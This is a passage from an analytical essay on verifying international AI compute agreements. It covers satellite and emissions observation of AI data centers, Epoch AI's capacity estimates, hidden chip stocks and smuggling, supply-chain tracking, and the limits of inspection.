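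This is a problem for one of the two rules Clark draws from the Indian case. That rule says that when a government denies planning something, analysts should start looking for evidence that it is. But innocent governments issue denials too, as Iraq did. Clark's other rule is more useful because it tells analysts which evidence to doubt and why. When an opponent knows in detail how a sensor works, analysts should treat that sensor as a possible channel for deception.

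Heuer recommends comparing several explanations, as the CIA analyst did with the fire at Rabta, and giving most weight to evidence that fits only one of them. He also suggests having a separate staff argue the case for deception when a question is too big for one analyst. He expects only small improvements from these methods.

### When a violation is worth the risk

A simple model that game theorists call an inspection game shows how much detection a watcher needs. Suppose a government gains b from a violation that nobody detects and loses c if the watcher catches it. If it puts the chance of detection at d, its expected gain is

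(1 − d)b − dc,

which is negative when d is greater than b/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 4 the threshold is 0.2, so a chance of detection just above one in five is enough to deter the violation.

Learning what a sensor looks for lets a violator lower d, the chance of detection. At a 50 percent chance, the violator expects to lose 1.5. If the violator cuts the chance to 10 percent, it expects to gain 0.5. Long projects are harder to protect because the risk accumulates. An independent chance of detection of only about 2.2 percent a year becomes 20 percent over ten years. India's final preparations, by contrast, took 52 days.

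Extra indicators help the watcher if they require separate countermeasures. Suppose a watcher has five independent indicators, each with a 10 percent chance of exposing the violation, so that d = 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If each indicator needs its own countermeasure, the government must defeat at least three to bring d below 0.2. At 0.25 each, defeating all five costs 1.25, which is more than the violation is worth, and defeating fewer also produces a net loss. But if one roof costing 0.25 hides all five indicators, the government gains 0.75.

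The d in the formula is the violator's own estimate, which may be wrong. If Soviet officers took the KH-11 for a weather satellite, it was excellent for collecting intelligence but deterred nothing. A watcher that wants to deter has to let the other side know it is looking, which gives them something to study.

The threshold also depends on what happens after detection. Moscow kept denying the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years after the Americans photographed it. If a government loses only as much by being caught as it hoped to gain (c = 1), d has to exceed 0.5. False accusations raise the threshold too. If a watcher has probability f of wrongly accusing a compliant government, and the accusation causes the same loss c, complying has an expected loss of fc and the threshold becomes (b + fc)/(b + c). A 10 percent chance of false accusation raises a threshold of 0.2 to 0.28.

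Checking costs money, so a watcher that expects no violations will want to stop, which makes cheating attractive again. Suppose a check costs 1, always finds a violation if there is one, and is worth 20 to the watcher when it does. The check is then worth making only if the chance of a violation is above 5 percent. If neither side can commit in advance, then in the model's equilibrium the watcher checks one time in five and the government cheats one time in twenty. A watcher that can commit to checking at random slightly more than one time in five can deter the violation entirely.

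### What makes an indicator last

An indicator is durable if the watched side can know all about it and still be unable to get rid of it. The most obvious candidates are signatures that the activity cannot avoid producing, such as the rock that comes out of a tunnel, though a state can sometimes hide these or switch to a method that does not produce them. Intelligence agencies had expected heavy electricity use to reveal a plant like Iraq's at Tarmiya, but buried cables hid the power supply. Iraq had also changed its whole method after 1981, and a bomb programme that does not use a reactor does not produce the heat that a reactor must release. The safest indicators are therefore ones that every known route to the goal produces, and there may not be many.

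A durable indicator should also be expensive to imitate, or the other side can hide the real signal among false alarms. Expense deters imitation only if it exceeds the value of the surprise. Egypt's repeated mobilisations before October 1973 were about as expensive as a signal can be, yet they still lulled the Israelis. In Whaley's data, false alerts preceded 17 of 102 operations that achieved surprise but only three of 61 that did not, which suggests that the Israeli experience was not unusual.

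In at least five of those 17, some of the warnings had been correct, but the attacker postponed. About 44 percent of the operations with a planned date started late. A good indicator can therefore lose its credibility without anyone faking it, as happened at Pokhran while successive Indian prime ministers hesitated.

A single trick is less likely to fool several independent sources. Intercepts, photographs and agents have little in common technically, but in 1944 one Soviet staff was arranging what all three picked up. Heuer notes that people trust a small amount of consistent evidence more than a larger amount with some contradictions, so a deceiver gains a lot by controlling most of the channels. The Soviets did not control every channel, since German agents seem to have seen through one display of dummy tanks.

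The watched side should not be able to predict every check. Swapping satellites' orbits seems to have confused Soviet trackers only for a while. Inspectors can be less predictable than satellites, but only if they can get in. The UN team at Abu Ghraib could not get in soon enough.

A watcher can also use concealment itself as an indicator. Whaley noticed that analysts who saw through camouflage used the discovery only to correct their maps of the real equipment. He found no case of anyone mapping the camouflage separately to see what plan it might serve. The researchers who searched the Chinese desert for domes did something close to this. The method will work less well against a builder who knows about it and puts covers over empty ground.

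## How AI data centers are observed from outside

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips that train AI systems and then run them for users. Companies have built most of these sites in the open, so outsiders could learn what they look like before there was any treaty to evade. Anyone checking a limit on AI would probably start with these buildings, because sensors can detect almost no trace of software or research ideas. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, illustrates how much hardware training requires by estimating that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, would have taken about 400,000 years to train on a single iPad. The computing used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year.

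The chips sit close together so they can exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and large machines around the building or on its roof release it into the air. Epoch therefore thinks that a giant AI project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project.

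Analysts compare the computing capacity of sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In late 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) site in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

### What shows from above

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a study by a trained imagery analyst, describes the parts of a large site that are visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. Epoch uses a similar list of parts.

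| Part | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | A very large building with a flat, usually pale roof | Warehouses look similar, but have trucks and loading bays |
| Substation | A grey slab with transformers and thin metal frames | It may be indoors, as in China and the UAE, or serve a neighbour |
| Backup generators | Identical narrow boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans | Some sites have much less backup power than they need at peak |
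| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans on top | The fans are distinct only at about 30 centimetres or better |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few fans, each up to several metres across | Some air-cooled equipment looks much the same |

Photographs show construction better than activity, since a finished building changes little in appearance once the chips are running. Thermal images can help detect activity. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a site in Texas, probably taken in 2023 by the SatVu satellite that failed that year. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026. Heat can show that computers are running without showing that they are running AI, as at the Texas site, which was mining cryptocurrency.

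Colossus 2 was also detectable from the exhaust of the gas power plant that supplies its electricity, about 1.5 kilometres away across the state line in Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured the plant's pollution with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the air over the United States every hour. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, far too coarse to show a turbine. The researchers rotated the images so that the wind always blew the same way, then averaged them over two-week periods. Subtracting the pattern from the months before the turbines arrived left a plume, and they calculated the emissions from its density and the wind speed.

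From March to mid-August 2026, the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the 47 kilograms the researchers expected from the 41 permanent turbines in the site's permit. Delays had left the company running temporary turbines, most of them without the catalysts that remove these gases. The 870 figure includes multiplication by 1.78, because the method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with their own monitors. Without that correction, emissions were still about ten times the expected rate. But TEMPO could not have detected emissions at the expected rate, so fitting the catalysts would remove this signature while the chips kept running.

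### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts turn pictures of cooling equipment into an estimate of computing capacity. They identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and measure them. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212.

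The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates the number of chips by multiplying the power each chip draws by about 1.74, to account for the other electronics around it, and dividing IT power by the result. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each could run about 57,000 chips. Multiplying that number by each chip's performance relative to an H100 gives the total in H100-equivalents.

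The cooling step can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. The model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures Epoch had, such as estimates based on a known number of chips. Epoch had used the same reference data to adjust the model, which weakens this test. It expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

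Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Estimating a data center's computing capacity also requires knowing the type of chip, which Epoch AI usually infers from who owns the chips in the building and what that company was buying about three months before it opened. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power and about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. An Amazon site in Indiana that runs Anthropic's models has more power, 1,037 megawatts, but only about 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At Huawei's Horinger site in China, the figure is about 480. An analyst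 who got the power right but assumed Horinger used Nvidia's newest chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, drawn from company reports and its own models. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

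### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation's first case was a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company Khazna announced the 100-megawatt project on 15 October 2024 and said it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which supports the company's claim.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Pictures from late May and June still show foundation work, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The claim was most likely optimistic publicity, though the Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the pictures much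 better.

The second case was Colossus, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, with about 200,000 chips. In 2024 the company was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane on a flight arranged for the purpose showed 35, which the Federation calls a clear violation. The turbines could also have been counted from satellite pictures, but nobody had done that. After the public complained, the company began removing the extra turbines. A satellite picture from October shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent ones that regulators had approved by then.

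The October picture covers one site on one day, so it doesn't prove that the company had changed its behaviour, although the Federation treats it as proof. Later that year the company began running temporary turbines for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, and it had 69 there by August 2026.

At Colossus, the analyst also estimated the capacity of a new substation from its size. The local utility had published 150 megawatts as the capacity of a similar substation, and it later confirmed that the company would receive another 150 megawatts. Epoch's cooling model gave 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site, and the published figure was 300. The Federation's analyst had worked on Epoch's survey, so this is not an independent check of the method.

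### How much Epoch has found

Epoch AI launched its survey in November 2025 with 13 of the largest sites in the United States, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Two press reports then gave opposite accounts of the survey's coverage. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted an estimate from Epoch's website that the surveyed sites held 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. TechSpot wrote that the 15 percent was in obscure facilities that Epoch had not found.

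TechSpot reversed the meaning of a sentence on Epoch AI's website, which was about the sites Epoch had found. Epoch's later figures are consistent with that meaning. *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, across 86 sites, in September 2026, and the estimate for 3 December was 46 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so between about a fifth and 70 percent of capacity may be outside the survey. The range is wide partly because Epoch estimates the world total from chip sales.

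Not all of the missing half is hidden compute, meaning chips or data centers unknown to a monitor. Epoch prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the smallest sites may have no cooling towers to find. Governments and commercial analysts may also know about sites that Epoch has not yet covered.

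Epoch usually finds a site by starting with news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media, then searching images of the area. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, for example, Epoch's analysts found out which county, saw freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Local permits often give the address and the number and size of the backup generators. The Federation doubts that anyone could reliably find large data centers without such leads, because the buildings can look too ordinary.

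This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's claim that such sites are difficult to hide, unless the claim assumes that someone knows roughly where to look. In the United States, newspapers and permit offices usually provide that information. A government that controlled both could withhold it, though thousands of construction workers would still know the location.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

China's data centers are harder to assess from outside. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) write in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own estimate, so they have a reason to stress the disagreement.

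*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch's study of a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so Epoch concluded that they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, it found four finished buildings with dense rows of cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

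Vapour over a cooling tower in one image and coloured ghosting around the fans in others showed which buildings were running. The ghosting appears around spinning fans because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's start of operation to June 2025 and counts three buildings in operation by August 2026. A local government notice suggested that the fourth was complete in September, and Epoch expected it to start operating by December.

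Epoch reduced its estimates by about a quarter to allow for empty space, using a reported occupancy rate for the whole district that satellite images cannot confirm. That leaves 170 megawatts in the three working buildings. Epoch estimated that they hold about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, based on its estimates of Huawei's chip sales and a four-month delay between sale and use.

The 90 percent interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 13 percent of its capacity, with a best estimate of 7 percent, so it is much smaller even at the top of the range. But if a treaty limited each site to, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch could not tell whether Huawei had exceeded the limit, because it falls well inside the range.

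Other Chinese designs may be harder to assess from outside. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus at Ulanqab, planned for up to 800 megawatts, whose cooling system has no central chillers. The heat still has to leave the buildings, but a model fitted to other cooling equipment might give a wrong estimate of how much.

### What pictures cannot settle

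Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images cannot show chips indoors, but replies that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Images taken during construction may also show where the rows of racks will go.

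Heim and Pilz are right to doubt that the type of chip can be identified from imagery, because Epoch has to get it from sales and ownership records. Their doubt about the number of chips is largely justified too, since the same power can run very different numbers depending on the type. They seem too pessimistic about power capacity, at least where the cooling equipment is visible and someone identifies it correctly. Sites typically use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch, and an ordinary photograph cannot show where in that range a particular site is.

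It is also hard to tell what the computers are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Horinger is a partial counterexample, because the cooling towers distinguished buildings that otherwise looked the same, but Epoch also had Huawei documents saying that the campus used servers designed for large AI models. The images also don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, and an agreement might treat these two uses quite differently.

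### Secrecy for business reasons

Companies could answer many of these questions but often choose not to. Developers commonly ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they buy land or apply for permits through shell companies whose names do not reveal the owner. The paperwork can be hard to find even when the owner is well known. Mississippi issued the permit for Colossus 2's turbines to MZX Tech LLC, so someone searching for SpaceXAI might miss it.

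No complete public list of data centers exists. Some companies publish their locations, but others say nothing until they are ready for publicity. At Ajman, construction yards were visible five months before Khazna announced the project. AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits* reports that large international operators in Germany treat their figures as trade secrets. Epoch often cannot find out which AI company is renting a building, even when it knows the owner.

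This secrecy is not evidence that a company intends to evade a treaty. No treaty yet limits AI computing capacity, and companies have ordinary reasons to be secretive. A landowner who knows the buyer is a large technology company will ask for more money, competitors can learn from expansion plans, and neighbours may organise against a site before the company has its permits.

Secrecy is therefore a poor indicator of cheating, for much the same reason that tanker trucks in Iraq were poor evidence of chemical weapons. If companies with nothing to hide from a treaty inspector routinely conceal where they build, an undisclosed site is weak evidence of its owner's intentions. It would be much stronger evidence if an agreement required owners to declare their sites, as START did for missile bases.

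## Hidden compute and indicators that are costly to fake

If an agreement made owners declare their AI sites, anyone planning to break it would need undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, looks at how small a hidden stock of chips would have to be to escape detection. They divide verification into three jobs: keeping declared sites from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to declared sites, and finding existing chips held elsewhere. The eight proposals they compare focus most on declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors can switch off a site they know about, and only a few companies make the chips, but a building with a small enough cluster looks like any other.

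### The 10-megawatt line

Their estimate of what a satellite can find depends mainly on cooling equipment, which changes with the size of the cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
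| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor condensers | Similar units serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. The number of candidate sites grows quickly as size falls. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

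The only test of the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are a very small sample, since a program that spotted half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. No site in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results would look the same if the real limit were 4 megawatts. The perfect score above the reported limit is hard to judge because the paper does not give the number of sites. If the program found all of 10 sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If it found all of 100, the rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

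False alarms also matter. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, inspectors in a country with a million large buildings would have a thousand false leads to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the sites are actively concealed, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say this range is very uncertain, and no experiment supports either end of it.

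### What a hidden cluster could do

A site of 10,000 might escape notice, and whether that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposals with a numerical limit usually cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The strictest in the comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷.

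Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40 percent of its rated speed. Dividing each limit by the cluster's total speed gives the time a violator would need to reach it.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

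Satellites that reliably found everything above 10 megawatts would therefore be nearly enough to enforce the loosest limits, since a violator would be unlikely to wait eight years to exceed them. The satellites would be nearly useless for enforcing the strictest limits, which a thousand chips could exceed in a month. Scher and colleagues accordingly propose monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s.

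The table assumes that each cluster works alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites. In their example, 100,000 H100s are divided among 20 data centers. Each data center would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and so fall below the line. They argue that a government could easily afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive.

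But having twenty sites also gives inspectors twenty chances to find one. If they had an independent 5 percent chance a year of finding each site, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that year (1 − 0.95²⁰), well above the one in five that deterred the violator in the earlier inspection game. A violator can make each site smaller and so harder to find, but would then have more sites to supply and staff.

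### Counting the chips

Another way to estimate how much compute could be hidden is to count all the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch groups together, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

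The paper's "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies the same total.

A million H100-equivalents would draw one gigawatt at 10 megawatts per 10,000, or 1.2 gigawatts by Scher and Thiergart's figure. Newer chips need less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Nebraska site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts of IT power, and at that rate a million would need about 440 megawatts. A single site with a million H100-equivalents would rival Colossus 2 and surely attract notice, but dividing them into clusters of 10,000 would create a hundred sites, each at the edge of what satellites can find.

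The bound may be too high, because most of the untraced chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models and national laboratories. The bound may also be much too low, because Epoch's figures show who owns a chip but not where it is, or even which country it is in. A government that ordered one of its own companies to hide chips would be hiding some of the 15.7 million that the paper counts as traced. The bound is therefore less useful against a state than against a private buyer, and a state is more likely to violate a treaty.

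The accounts also contain errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had effectively counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. This had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the whole unexplained remainder.

The count stops at the end of 2025, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, and an unexplained 5 percent would be 2.5 million.

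### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling is one way that chips go unaccounted for. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached the country illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. Epoch allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

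The public allegations, most of them unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000 processors. Half of that total comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. In another case, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

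Comparing two records of the same chips revealed the Megaspeed gap, and customs data allow a similar check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the discrepancy does not prove smuggling. But to remove it, a smuggler would have to get matching false entries into both countries' records, which is harder than forging one invoice.

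This record probably overstates the leakage to expect under a treaty that China had joined. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have been able to sell openly, with dozens of dealers advertising and talking to reporters. But this openness has also made the trade easier to study. A government buying for itself would not need dealers, so journalists could not learn about its purchases by interviewing them.

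### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret buildings, partly because small clusters are hard to find. They also point out that over 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who went from building to building would spend most of their time in places with no AI chips, some of which hold a government's secret networks, and they would still need to count the chips once inside.

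Koopmanschap and Barten's best argument is that there are few places to watch. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. They report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then check that it arrives at a declared site and stays there. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity.

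Tracking covers only the chips made after it starts. Owners would have to declare older chips, and any they left out would stay hidden unless someone found them. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of it will always be less than a year old, and 94 percent less than three years old. A register of new chips that began three years before an agreement took effect would therefore cover nearly all of the stock without a search for old chips.

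China's own chip production is the main gap. Huawei designs chips that Chinese factories make, and foreign inspectors would need access to those factories. Production is small for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data center construction. That seems right, since a register cannot reveal chips that were never entered in it, but a large secret site might still be visible from above.

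### Inspectors and people who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three use hardware: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. An inspector could compare the data from these with the owner's account of what the chips have been doing. Someone would also have to check the hardware itself, for example by scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the published design, in case the maker had added a way to falsify its logs. Much of this technology does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around it until researchers solve the remaining problems.

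A cable tap cannot monitor a chip that isn't connected to it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, the other three methods, rely on people and can also reveal hidden sites. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images below all six methods, as a supplement. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford also proposes interviews and whistleblowers, and adds inspections of chip factories and monitoring of electricity use. Both reports include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to see a suspicious place. These would be valuable at a small site, where a tip and a visit could resolve questions that satellite images cannot.

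Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 63 percent with 200 people, but under 10 percent with 20. Smaller sites need fewer staff, so whistleblowing also becomes less effective as clusters shrink, although chip suppliers, builders and the researchers who use the results may know something too.

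The tens of thousands of staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme kept its size secret for about 15 years, so the real chance per person could be far lower than 0.5 percent. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three personnel methods would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. States could nevertheless use these methods sooner than the others.

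### Which signs would last

A violator who knows that inspectors look for heat still cannot eliminate it at a very large data center. But empty halls with cooling towers cost much less than halls full of chips, so a state could build them to create false alarms.

Electricity demand is an imperfect sign of a hidden data center. The grid's records will not show the demand of a site that generates its own power, as Colossus 2 openly does. Steady demand of 10 megawatts is also common at other kinds of sites. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, which together can draw more than 10 gigawatts, and smelters and chemical plants also run day and night. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests inspecting all aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted one into a data center.

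The paper also expresses doubt that any large data center currently gets its power through buried lines. The doubt is probably justified, but no owner has yet had a treaty to evade, and Iraq buried the supply to Tarmiya when it had a reason to. Still, governments can share electricity data with foreign inspectors more readily than satellite intelligence.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that images and power records are independent, so a site that escapes one may show up in the other. This is true of a large site in an ordinary-looking building, but less true of smaller clusters, which have both less cooling equipment and less unusual electricity bills. More efficient chips also weaken both signs.

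Chip production looks like a more durable indicator. Every known way of training a leading model needs large numbers of advanced chips, and for now nobody can make those without a huge factory and equipment from a few suppliers. A count of chips is also hard to fake. An owner could move half of a declared cluster elsewhere and fill the empty racks with dummies, but an inspector could expose them by giving the cluster a calculation that only the full number of chips could finish in time. The inspector would have to make sure that no chips elsewhere were helping.

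Human sources are useful to inspectors because they are the least predictable. A violator can calculate when a satellite will pass and how much heat a data hall gives off, but cannot know which engineer will talk. Inspectors cannot know this either, so they could not count on a tip arriving before the training run finished.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Baker and colleagues adapted their approach from one the IAEA uses. A leading AI model needs advanced chips, just as a bomb programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium. In both cases a few suppliers control essential equipment, and the largest facilities are hard to hide.

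Chips are much easier to move and store than a reactor, though, and they leave less behind. Inspectors found uranium particles at al-Kibar even after Syria had cleared the site. If someone trained a model in a warehouse and then took the chips away, there would be no such particles to find. It is also as hard to see what a chip is being used for as it is to see what a fermenter is growing.

The amount needed also differs. A plutonium warhead takes several kilograms of metal, and physics limits how far that can be reduced. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers find better methods. Computing per watt also improves, by about 1.6-fold a year according to Scher and Thiergart. If better methods also cut the computing required by a factor of three each year (an invented figure), a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and 100 megawatts today would fall below the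 10-megawatt line in about a year and a half. After three years it would need about 3,700 H100-equivalents and less than one megawatt.

An agreement with a high compute limit could probably survive a party that hides some chips, at least for a few years, if governments started tracking production early. A limit as low as 10²⁴ operations leaves almost no room for missing chips. Even a high limit would have to come down as methods improved, or it would no longer prevent the capabilities it was meant to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on some kinds of research could slow these improvements. Such a ban would be harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people with a modest number of computers can do much of the research.
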